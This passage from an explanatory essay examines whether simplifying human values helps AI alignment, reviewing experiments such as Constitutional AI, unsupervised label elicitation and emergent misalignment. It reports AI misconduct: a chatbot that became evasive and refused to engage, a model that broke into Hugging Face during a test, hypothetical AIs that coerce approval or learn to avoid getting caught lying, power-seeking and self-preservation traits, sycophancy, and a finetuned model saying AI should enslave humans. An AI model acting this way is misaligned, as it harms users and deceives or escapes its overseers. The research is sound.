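He also argues that alignment can't be divided into simpler problems and solved one at a time. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, he considers an AI designed to be indifferent to one way of switching it off. It won't deliberately stop anyone from pressing the off button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. To protect the button, it would need to understand what the button is for and weigh that against other things people care about.

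The sequence has mixed implications for simplifying values. Armstrong thinks an AI that generalised well could start from a short list of principles, just as Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* can understand an order to destroy the ring without being told not to kill everyone on the way. But he wants the AI to add to the list's meaning as it learns. An AI told to prevent suffering can't discard the concept of suffering the way scientists could discard the idea of a life force when it stopped being useful. Armstrong expects that such concepts will often become more complex over time. He also thinks the starting values needn't be fully consistent, because the AI would fill the gaps much as a person does. If so, developers could skip much of the work of finding conflicts between values and distilling them.

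His method has three stages. The AI recognises that a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, finds the concepts that apply, and weighs them to reach a verdict. When it is unsure, it asks a person. *Value generalisation 2*, a post in the sequence, argues that language models are good at weighing concepts but much worse at choosing the right ones.

Armstrong informally tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 with an adapted version of the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. His version never mentioned a chicken and described Diogenes' exhibit as a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid. The model identified the fellow as human. It recognised the resemblance to the original story but did not suspect a chicken. This is weak evidence because the description would also fool many people, and Armstrong acknowledges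 that it was misleading. One reader objected that a phrase like "a featherless biped" carries only about 83 bits of information, while anyone in the room would have seen the chicken.

The same reader's more serious worry was that an AI may understand human concepts well but then acquire different goals when developers reward it for completing tasks. The reader thought OpenAI's models mostly pursued success at their current task, in the narrowest plausible sense, and mentioned one that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. Armstrong agrees that understanding values isn't enough, and wants the AI's goals to include the method of extending those values from the beginning.

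The sequence doesn't report a full experiment on this proposal, and Armstrong told a reader that he wouldn't share all the details of his plan. He hopes to test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any person would. But he also argues that values have no ground truth to test against. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the example of whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this question, but people still care how an AI does it. Armstrong's test would therefore need some agreement on whose extensions count as good.

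He expects his method to make AI more capable as well, since an AI that can extend values to new situations will probably understand those situations better. He would rather take that risk early, with weaker systems, than add the method to powerful ones later.

### Correcting an AI's desires too much or too little

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes calls the risk of fixing an AI's values in advance under-sculpting, and the risk of letting them keep changing over-sculpting. He has in mind a future AI that learns somewhat like a brain, with one process that updates its beliefs and another that adjusts its desires to match a reward.

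If developers let the second process run too long, the AI's desires will fit the reward too closely, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward includes people's approval, the AI might kidnap their families to force them to approve. If developers stop the process early, the AI keeps desires defined by vague concepts such as "helpfulness", which it may apply badly in situations nobody foresaw. Its desires will also depend on what it happened to learn before the process stopped.

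Training an AI on distilled values and then preventing them from changing risks under-sculpting. Simplifying the values may not make over-sculpting less likely either, because Byrnes doubts that the desire developers want is simpler than similar but bad desires. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what others believe. He expects an AI to learn the second first, because people visibly react when they catch someone misleading them. Developers could therefore distil a perfect rule against lying and still train an AI to avoid getting caught.

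Distilled values would help more if they were precise enough to apply in any future. Byrnes knows of no concept that is precise in every future an AI could bring about, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to help protect society from dangerous AI systems. Even "do not lie" is imprecise, since it is unclear whether editing a digital mind's memories counts as lying.

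Byrnes thinks people overestimate how well concepts such as "human flourishing" will extend to unfamiliar situations. When they ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own sense of what is good, which an AI may not share. Some readers were more optimistic because current language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes replied that many of those cases aren't really new to the models, because human writing is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He also expects future systems to rely less on imitating people.

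He doesn't offer a complete solution, but he thinks human compassion avoids some of the danger by learning selectively. On his account, people learn what others feel when those others are present, and the learning pauses in their absence. This is partly why most people don't gradually learn to harm absent friends whenever they could get away with it. Developers could try something similar with distilled values by letting an AI revise them only in response to people's carefully considered verdicts. They would then need people who could reliably judge cases much stranger than the daughter's lie.

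## Experiments with language models

No published experiment seems to test the whole proposal by comparing a model trained on distilled values with one trained on raw judgements. Researchers have tested parts of it by comparing short lists of principles with long ones, training models on labels that agree with each other, and measuring how training on one value changes a model's behaviour elsewhere.

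### One general principle against many specific ones

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles. A language model then picks which of two answers to a question better follows a principle from the list. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score answers. They then train a chatbot to give answers that score well.

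Kundu, Bai and colleagues used this method in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) to test whether one general principle could replace a list of specific ones. They wanted to discourage chatbots from expressing five traits: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy themselves, a desire for their own identity, and a liking for risk. They trained one preference model using a few principles written for each trait, and another using nine versions of the principle "do what's best for humanity". Both models used the same questions and pairs of answers, so any difference between them came from the principles.

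Kundu and colleagues tested the general and specific principles on nine sets of about 1,000 questions. A typical question asked whether the AI would say that it ought to shape the world's politics to serve its own goals. On some traits, the general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones. The general principles did worst on the desire for an identity, where the preference model scored the safer answer higher nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity.

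They also trained a preference model on the general principles, using a wider range of 97,706 questions. It recognised conventionally harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm, although none of its training examples were aimed at that kind of harm.

These results favour short lists, but the test was easier than it looks. Several of the nine general principles mention threats to humanity or instruct the model to prefer an AI that puts humanity's good above its own interests, which gives the model a strong hint about power and self-preservation. The researchers also wrote the principles themselves, so the experiment compares few principles with many but doesn't test whether anyone can distil good principles from people's judgements.

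When Kundu and colleagues trained a chatbot on the general principles alone, it became evasive after about 250 training steps. When asked what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, it told the user to seek advice from human experts. The chatbot avoided harm but had too little to limit its caution, like an AI that values truth but has lost the sympathy that limited its truth-telling. Adding human judgements about helpfulness solved the problem. The resulting chatbot was about as helpful as one trained on Anthropic's more specific list of principles, and crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless.

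### What the model adds to a short principle

Kundu and colleagues tested the same nine general principles on models of five sizes, from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and the principles seemed to be effective against the problematic traits only at the largest size. That threshold is now out of date, since much smaller models have become far more capable, but the result suggests that how well a short principle works depends on what the model has already learnt.

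*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal interpretation, argues that a model told to do what is "good for humanity" will fill in the meaning from its training data. The model may therefore favour the views most common in that data, and developers may find this hard to detect before release. Kundu and colleagues also consider it a significant drawback that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

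As with "be a decent person", the experiment shortened the instructions without necessarily simplifying the values. If the chatbot behaves well in a new situation, that may be because it has a detailed concept of human welfare, which is close to the opposite of what values regularisation recommends.

*C3AI* (2025) comes closer to distilling a set of principles. It starts with 58 principles from Anthropic and 300 conversations about harmful requests. It uses a statistical method called exploratory graph analysis to group principles that favour similar answers, then uses the groups to choose 15 principles for training a model. The paper reports that the shorter constitution improved safety scores and preserved general reasoning. However, much of what such a method removes is duplication, and even the final 15 include four principles about cultural sensitivity. Removing duplicates loses little,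 but values regularisation would also drop judgements that nothing else on the list could replace.

Other researchers have kept the training target complex instead of simplifying it. *SpecAlign* (2026) turns AI companies' long, complex specification documents into detailed training examples, concentrating on cases near the boundary between what a rule permits and what it forbids. Across several models and specifications, this training improved compliance with the rules without making the models too cautious or reducing their general abilities. This shows that models can learn complicated targets. But measuring compliance with the specification used in training doesn't reveal what a model will do in cases the specification has no rule for.

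### Labels that predict each other

In the studies so far, people still wrote the principles. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do almost entirely without human judgements. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained further as an assistant.

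The search scores a set of labels by

U = α × P − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the other labels. I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes reduce it.

Their example has four claims about harm. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code, again in both directions. The table shows invented probabilities for the model's labels, and the formula counts each contradiction twice.

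| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label | α × P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and correct code are more harmless | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All four | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first set beats the second because both of its labels follow from one concept of harm. But calling everything true scores highest, since a row of identical labels is easy to continue. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly:

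1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by some amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

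It then repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples it has already labelled. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 rounds. Accepting such changes early on lets the search escape from a poor set of labels.

The score resembles the complexity term in misfit + λ × complexity, because labels that the model can predict from each other have a short description in the model's own terms. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea into a theory of coherence as a form of regularisation, in which the pretrained model determines what counts as simple, and argues that this protects against overfitting when there are few labelled examples. However, Wen and colleagues' score has no term for misfit with human judgements, so the search looks for the simplest pattern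 by the model's standards, whether or not people agree with it.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues trained models on the labels from their search and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table gives their accuracy on new examples of the same tasks.

| Task | Labels from the search | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
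| Is this answer to a question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |
| Which of two answers is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |

The fourth task is the most relevant to human values. One person judged each pair in the training data, while the test used the majority verdict of four people. The search's labels predicted that verdict slightly better than individual human judgements did. This supports the claim that raw judgements contain noise that training can pick up, but it doesn't show that developers could remove the noise by distilling those same judgements, because the search didn't use them.

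Another comparison better isolates the effect of consistency. The researchers added random errors to correct labels until these were exactly as accurate as the labels from the search. Models that used the labels with random errors always did worse. Labels with equally many mistakes can therefore differ in how well models learn a task from them. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels from the search worked better because they matched the model's own understanding of what was correct.

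Consistency didn't guarantee accuracy, though. The people who guessed which blog post a man had written never contradicted themselves, but they were right only 60% of the time. Removing the explicit logical rules made the results on true and false answers only moderately worse. When comparing how helpful answers were, though, the search without those rules almost always gave every pair the same label. The researchers credit most of their success to mutual predictability and say the logical rules mainly prevent this uniform labelling.

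Wen and colleagues tested the search on a task designed to make it fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which the preferred one always contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The labels from the search were no better than guesses, because how the model judges poems has no particular connection with the sun.

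The poem test matters for human values because people care about many things that a model wouldn't predict. A preference can be entirely consistent and simple enough to state in a few words, yet still disappear if the model has no basis for predicting it. The woman's verdict on the daughter at the bedside might survive, since human writing contains plenty of sympathy for comforting lies, but a promise that matters only within her family might not.

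Starting the search from a few human verdicts probably wouldn't solve this. In a test on true and false answers, accuracy fell only moderately when every starting label was wrong, because the search corrected those labels as it went. This is useful when people are mistaken, but if they are right and the model's concept is wrong, the search could remove their verdicts in the same way.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of answers with a version of the search, trained a preference model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on conversation and safety but worse on maths and programming, perhaps because the human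 labels for those subjects were especially good. The researchers still think people must write the principles and check how a model interprets them.

### When the model settles on the wrong pattern

Labels can be coherent because they all track something other than what was asked about. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that train with no labels, or with labels only for an easier task. In place of Wen and colleagues' algorithm, they used a method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly labels examples and learns from its previous labels. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy.

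The researchers first added irrelevant features to maths solutions, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with one of the solutions, whether or not it was right. The extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The character's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points, presumably because agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation.

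Another experiment used political statements that were independently labelled for accuracy and political leaning. When the task was to judge accuracy, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, though the repeated-labelling method was an exception.

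Developers who distilled values this way could end up with a simple, consistent set based on the wrong thing. If a model's judgments depend more on whether a speaker sounds polite than on whether he is honest, it might consistently approve of polite liars, and a check for contradictions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

In a further test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. They wanted a method to be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every method without the correct labels was about as confident about both. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. Even so, it illustrates a danger in applying such methods to incomplete preferences. A method that pushes every label towards true or false may give an unwarranted firm answer where a person has no ranking or where people reasonably disagree.

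### Removing pairs that don't fit

Developers could also start with people's preferences and remove any that the other preferences don't support. Gao and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on part of a preference dataset and identified pairs in the rest that these models predicted badly. Leaving out the pairs predicted worst raised the final model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to everyday requests, by 9 to 16%.

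The models improved after the judgements that fitted worst were removed, which seems to support values regularisation. But Gao and colleagues argue that the removed pairs were too difficult for the model, not necessarily mistaken, and that a more capable model can learn from harder pairs. If so, removing them helped a weaker model but could hold back a stronger one. The experiment measured answers to ordinary requests, so it also can't show whether the removed pairs would have mattered in a situation unlike the training data.

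A badly predicted preference can be a mistake, a hard case or a minority view. A filter based only on how well each verdict is predicted would treat all three alike, so it would probably drop the woman's sympathy for the daughter along with her favouritism towards her friend.

### Values that a model represents alike

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that coherent values hold up better. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. They found enough examples for 49 of them and trained a separate model on each, using 4,000 pairs of answers per value. They repeated this with synthetic examples and with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

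They tested each trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a is how often the original model followed a value, and a′ is how often the trained model did, the change is

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a
- (a′ − a) / a if a′ is smaller

Suppose a model's answers favour honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it on kindness raises this rate to 70%, the score is 0.25, because the rate has risen by a quarter of the gap between 60% and 100%. If the rate instead falls to 45%, the score is −0.25, because it has lost a quarter of its original value.

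Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training. Comparing the written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45. A method that assumes two values affect each other equally could have reached at most about 0.89.

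In this experiment, the similarity between descriptions of values was very little help in predicting how training on one value would affect another. This weakens a practical argument for values regularisation, because supporters hope that people could inspect a short list of values and foresee how an AI trained on it would behave. A careful human reader might do better than the software that compared the descriptions, but people would probably still need to test the trained model.

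To study several values together, Liu and colleagues drew 64 random sets of six values and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on each set. They measured a set's coherence as the average similarity of the model's internal representations across all 15 pairs of values in it. To test each model under pressure, they inserted a reply that violated its values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and added a follow-up message from the user. A robust model would return to its values instead of continuing to violate them.

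Among the 64 sets, more coherent ones tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.43, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. When the researchers measured coherence from the written descriptions, the correlation was only 0.12, which could easily have arisen by chance.

This result supports the idea that an AI holds on to related values more firmly. It is weaker evidence on whether the values should be fewer or simpler, because every set contained six. Coherence here means that the model represents the values similarly, but values can differ without conflicting. The researchers also judged each model by its own six values, so a model trained on six versions of honesty might pass easily even if it had lost all sympathy.

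### Narrow lessons that spread

Training on one kind of behaviour can change a model far more than developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of the harmful answers said that AI should enslave humans.

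The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the assistant's reason for writing it. This is another reason to keep people's explanations along with their verdicts. If a model is given only the verdict that the daughter's lie was wrong, it might learn that truth matters or that comforting the dying doesn't.

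Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 raises a similar concern about narrow rules. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might come to put protecting itself above meeting the person's needs. Anthropic therefore generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. This is a developer's reason for its approach, not a controlled comparison, but the insecure-code results show that the mechanism is plausible.

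Liu and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer made them flatter users more and make substantially more errors. This seems to be a real case of an admirable value, kindness, doing harm when it isn't limited by enough concern for truth.

Some results suggest that models organise behaviour along a few broad directions. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of one misaligned model and used it to suppress bad behaviour in other models that had become misaligned through training on different data. Liu and colleagues found that different models judged the similarity of values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. They also sorted 266 values from conversations with Claude into four groups, roughly concerning caring relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and integrity.

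If values vary along a few directions, a small number of well-chosen examples could shift many kinds of behaviour at once. This would make distilled values easy to teach, but it would also make mistakes more harmful, because a bad example could affect behaviour as widely as a good one. It would also be hard to use such examples to add anything missing from the model's existing concept of good behaviour.

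### How far the effects last

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests whether lessons about good behaviour persist as situations become less like the training data. Researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. The third received neither set. All three then had further training in reasoning, maths and programming, but none in safety.

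The tests moved gradually away from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the copy that had read about bad behaviour did worst.
- In conversation, the two mostly scored about the same, and usually at least as well as the third copy. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better.
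- When the models carried out tasks, the average scores of all three were not significantly different.

Testing only near the training data would therefore have suggested a lasting difference that barely appeared elsewhere. OpenAI speculates that both sets of documents helped in conversation because they made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. The experiment doesn't compare simple values with complicated ones, but it shows why developers should test values regularisation at several distances from the training data and repeat those tests after any later training.

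Practising good behaviour may have more lasting effects than reading about it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. The model improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, it improved on health tests even when the researchers left out all training data about health and science. Hostile prompts also affected the model much less, but it remained just as responsive to helpful instructions.

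Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on documents about traits they wanted it to have, then on conversations in which it displayed them. Training on the conversations was effective, and the traits carried over to unfamiliar tests.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a limited set of traits to guide behaviour across many situations. They don't show whether a shorter or more consistent set would have done better, because none of the three experiments varied the set's length or consistency.

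### Who decides what counts as good

The choice of judge can reverse a result. Kundu and colleagues measured their chatbots' harmfulness in two ways. A language model rated conversations from 0 to 4, and by this measure the chatbot trained only on the general principles was the least harmful. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and were told to penalise evasiveness when both were harmless. In these comparisons, the same chatbot did worse as training continued. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the shortest set of values was also the safest.

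Many of the other experiments also rely on models as judges. A preference model based on Claude 4 Opus scored Wen and colleagues' two assistants, and a language model rated how closely answers followed each of the values in Liu and colleagues' study. Such judges allow researchers to test thousands of cases. But a judge that learned from similar text may interpret a principle as the trained model does, and then it will rate that model's mistakes as correct.

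Using human judges doesn't solve the problem if researchers test only the cases on which people agree. Kundu and colleagues' test of conventional harmfulness contains 500 comparisons, and four crowdworkers agreed on every one. Wen and colleagues used the majority of four verdicts, so a model could ignore the minority without lowering its score. If three people condemned the daughter's lie and one excused it, a model that no longer gave any weight to sympathy for her would still get full marks. These choices give clearer scores, but they remove many of the cases in which simplified values are most likely to leave something out.

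## Which parts of human values to drop

Researchers who test models only on cases where people agree can unintentionally drop part of what people value. Developers who distil values into a consistent set have to choose which beliefs to drop, because some widely shared moral beliefs contradict each other.

### The mere addition paradox

A famous example comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit published it in 1984 as the mere addition paradox. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives a version with three worlds. We divide their populations by 100,000 so that they fit into a village. A welfare level of 100 means a wonderful life, 1 means a life barely worth living, and a level below zero means a life worse than none.

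| World | Inhabitants | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 at 101, plus 990 others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | The same 1,000 people as in A+, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, since the original ten gain a little and the newcomers are glad to be alive. Z seems better than A+, since the same people have more welfare in total, shared equally. So Z seems better than A. The same steps work however happy the people in A are, provided Z contains enough people. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most philosophers reject it.

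In Parfit's original version, the first ten people gain nothing from the newcomers, which is why he calls the addition "mere". Huemer gives the original ten an extra point so that even someone who cares only about them has a reason to prefer A+.

Four claims therefore can't all be true:

1. It is an improvement to make everyone better off and add people whose lives are worth living.
2. If two worlds contain the same people, the one with more welfare, shared more equally, is better.
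3. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. A is better than Z.

A person could sincerely hold all four claims her whole life, because she never has to design a population. An AI with enough power over the future might have to act on them, and what it did would depend on which claim its developers had dropped.

| Claim dropped | What the AI might do in an extreme case |
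|---|---|
| 1 | Turn down a free benefit to the ten villagers in order to prevent 990 worthwhile lives |
| 2 | Start from Z and take 2 points from each of 990 people to give 98 points to each of the other ten, destroying 1,000 points overall |
| 3 | Steer the village from A to A+, then to Z, then back to A over the generations, wasting resources each time |
| 4 | Let a small, very happy population give way to a vast one whose lives are barely worth living |

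Theories that drop the first claim can go wrong in other ways. If only average welfare matters, adding one miserable person at −10 to world A is better than adding the 990, because it leaves the average at 90 instead of about 2. Some philosophers count a life as an improvement only if it exceeds a critical level, say 10. On this view, a life at 3 counts as −7, so 1,000 such lives total −7,000 and are far worse than ten people in agony at −100, who total −1,100.

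Dropping the third claim may still leave the AI with no permissible action. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) explains that philosophers can restate the paradox in terms of what one ought to do, without assuming that "better than" carries over from one pair to the next. In that version, every available action is forbidden.

Developers can't avoid the contradictions in human values by letting the AI learn from people's choices. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that people who hold contradictory principles will make contradictory choices when they compare outcomes two at a time. He adds that the problem already exists on a small scale, for example in software that helps hospitals ration care, which has to trade off the length, quality and number of lives.

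Huemer drops the fourth claim. He thinks an intuition is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with several firmer ones, a known bias could explain it, independent arguments count against it, nothing else supports it, and the contrary view has a simple explanation. He argues that the dislike of Z meets all five tests. People imagine living in each world and prefer the one where they would be happier, which ignores how many others get to live. They also underestimate what small amounts add up to. Most would guess that folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half 50 times would make it less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

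Here a philosopher regularises human values down to one very simple rule, which is to prefer the world with the greater total welfare. His explanations of the bias are plausible, but they give much more reason to distrust people's verdict on Z than to let an AI bring Z about. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the unwelcome conclusions into an AI while people disagree so much about which to accept.

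### Values with a suspect origin

Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that some or all of our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them, and it rewarded reproduction rather than moral accuracy. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the reasoning with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery takes away your reason for the belief, though the belief could still be true.

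If such an argument succeeds, developers should drop the verdict but not replace it with its opposite. For example, an evolutionary explanation of people's disgust at incest is not evidence that incest is permissible.

In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008), Huemer turns debunking into a procedure for sorting intuitions, with four rules:

- Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, and not on any single one.
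- Avoid intuitions that are peculiar to one culture or that flatter one's own society.
- Distrust those that favour behaviour likely to spread one's genes.
- Distrust those that favour oneself.

His best example is sexual morality. Many people have strongly condemned homosexuality, but attitudes towards it in ancient Greece were much milder, which suggests that the condemnation depends on where and when a person was born. If developers distilled values from a society that condemned it, these rules would remove the condemnation and leave simpler and kinder values.

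The same rules also cast doubt on the belief that killing newborn babies is wrong. Huemer cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who notes that evolution gave adults a protective instinct, that babies look small and helpless, and that Plato, Aristotle and Seneca endorsed killing deformed infants. Huemer concludes that this intuition is an especially strong candidate for being a product of bias. Most people would instead conclude that the rules are flawed. A belief can be true even if its origin is suspect. If developers removed this belief from an AI's values, the AI would have less reason to protect babies.

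An AI could also take debunking further than its developers intended. In an example from Dale and Saad, developers train an AI to discard the belief that only humans matter, on the grounds that it comes from tribal instincts. The AI then notices that people's special concern for friends and family has a similar origin, and discards that concern too. It might even debunk the values its developers gave it, since it would know that evolution also shaped the people who chose them.

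Dale and Saad therefore think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little. A safe AI could become dangerous if it accepted a bad debunking argument, and even a sound one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe.

Huemer argues that even if evolution and culture have affected most intuitions, agreement among them can show which to trust. In his example, six people witness a robbery. Two report the same number plate, and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the shared plate is almost certainly right, because the odds against any two matching by luck are about 145 million to one. This works only if the witnesses haven't conferred, so agreement between judgements that come from the same instinct or upbringing doesn't show that they are right.

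Huemer, like one of Hanson's critics, believes that only someone who accepts objective moral facts can revise values this way. Developers who just want to find out what a woman really values could still tell her where a verdict came from and ask whether she stands by it. But her answer, rather than the verdict's origin, would then be the justification for dropping it.

The 2026 proposal *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* takes almost the opposite view, defining "human values" as the moral intuitions that humans evolved. These intuitions give clear answers to some questions, such as whether AI should kill everyone, but little or no guidance on many others, so they rank only some outcomes. The proposal counts disapproval of incest as part of human values because it evolved, which is much the same reason Huemer distrusts it.

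This avoids debunking by changing the question from what is right to what humans are like. But it still has to treat some reactions as mistakes, and it judges them by whether they suit the species' survival and reproduction. It argues, for instance, that people who feel they owe moral concern to AI systems are making a maladaptive error, because AI systems didn't evolve. Dale and Saad suggest that excluding digital minds might itself be a bias left over from ancestral conditions. Fitness is also a strange guide to what people value. Someone who uses contraception because she wants only one child may be reducing her reproductive success, but she isn't mistaken about her own values.

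### Values people wish they didn't have

Developers could instead drop the desires a person would rather not have. Addiction is the best case for doing this. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who craves the drug and hates the craving. Few people would object if an AI acting for him gave the craving no weight.

Using meta-preferences this way lets people choose which of their own values to drop, but the choice relies on how they see themselves or want others to see them. A man might wish he enjoyed opera instead of football because his colleagues like opera. He might mention this wish readily but seldom admit how much he looks forward to Saturday's match. An AI that simplified everyone's values this way might gradually remove jokes, idleness and most of what people do in private.

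To detect such cases, developers could ask each person whether he would still want the change if nobody else ever found out. The addict would probably say yes. The football fan might say no, in which case developers should not drop his interest in football.

However, some mistaken wishes would survive that question. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a slave called Jim escape, though he has grown up believing that this is theft. He sets out to report Jim, but can't bring himself to do it, and instead deceives the men hunting for runaways. Afterwards he decides that he is weak and badly brought up. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show how sympathy can be better than conscience. If an AI had consulted Huck's meta-preferences, it would have dropped his sympathy for Jim and kept his respect for the slave-owner's property.

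### Values on which people disagree

Another option is to keep only the values nearly everyone accepts. Stuart Armstrong points out that people disagree enormously about morality but much less about what a cautious machine should avoid damaging. Almost anyone would tell a robot not to smash vases but not to worry about disturbing the air in a room.

Armstrong argues more broadly that an AI still needs to be told which effects matter. He imagines an AI with an output that either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light. A scoring rule that penalised yellow lights heavily enough would rate the war as the smaller disturbance, even though the light seems obviously harmless. No purely abstract definition of "low impact" excludes such a rule. Developers need some human judgement to exclude it, but they can choose a judgement that people share, which is easier than settling the whole of morality.

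Agreement works less well for deciding what to aim for. People who agree about the vases may disagree about whether a city should spend money on hospitals or concert halls. Widespread agreement can also be wrong, as in a society that keeps slaves. Dale and Saad note that a successful debunking argument could support protecting animals whatever the majority preferred.

### Collective Constitutional AI

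In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried selecting principles by agreement. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then did the following:

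1. They removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, technically impossible or duplicates of others.
2. They selected statements with broad support from both of the opinion groups that Polis had found in the votes.
3. They merged similar ideas, so that the result would be about as long as the constitution Anthropic had written itself.
4. They reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between two answers.

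Polis measures broad support for a statement roughly by multiplying the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose one group has 600 members and the other 400. A statement that 70% of each group accepts scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one accept a statement, its overall support is also 70%, but it scores only 0.36. Multiplying the shares stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But it doesn't help the smaller group keep a value that matters mainly to its own members. If 95% of the smaller group and 30% of the larger one accept a statement, it scores about 0.29.

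Some of the statements the organisers dropped mattered little, such as the suggestion that an AI should be an ordained minister. But the final constitution also left out two statements that the groups disagreed about, one saying that an AI should give priority to the needs of marginalised communities and the other that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. An AI advising on housing policy will still have to weigh these things, and will do so according to whatever it has learnt elsewhere.

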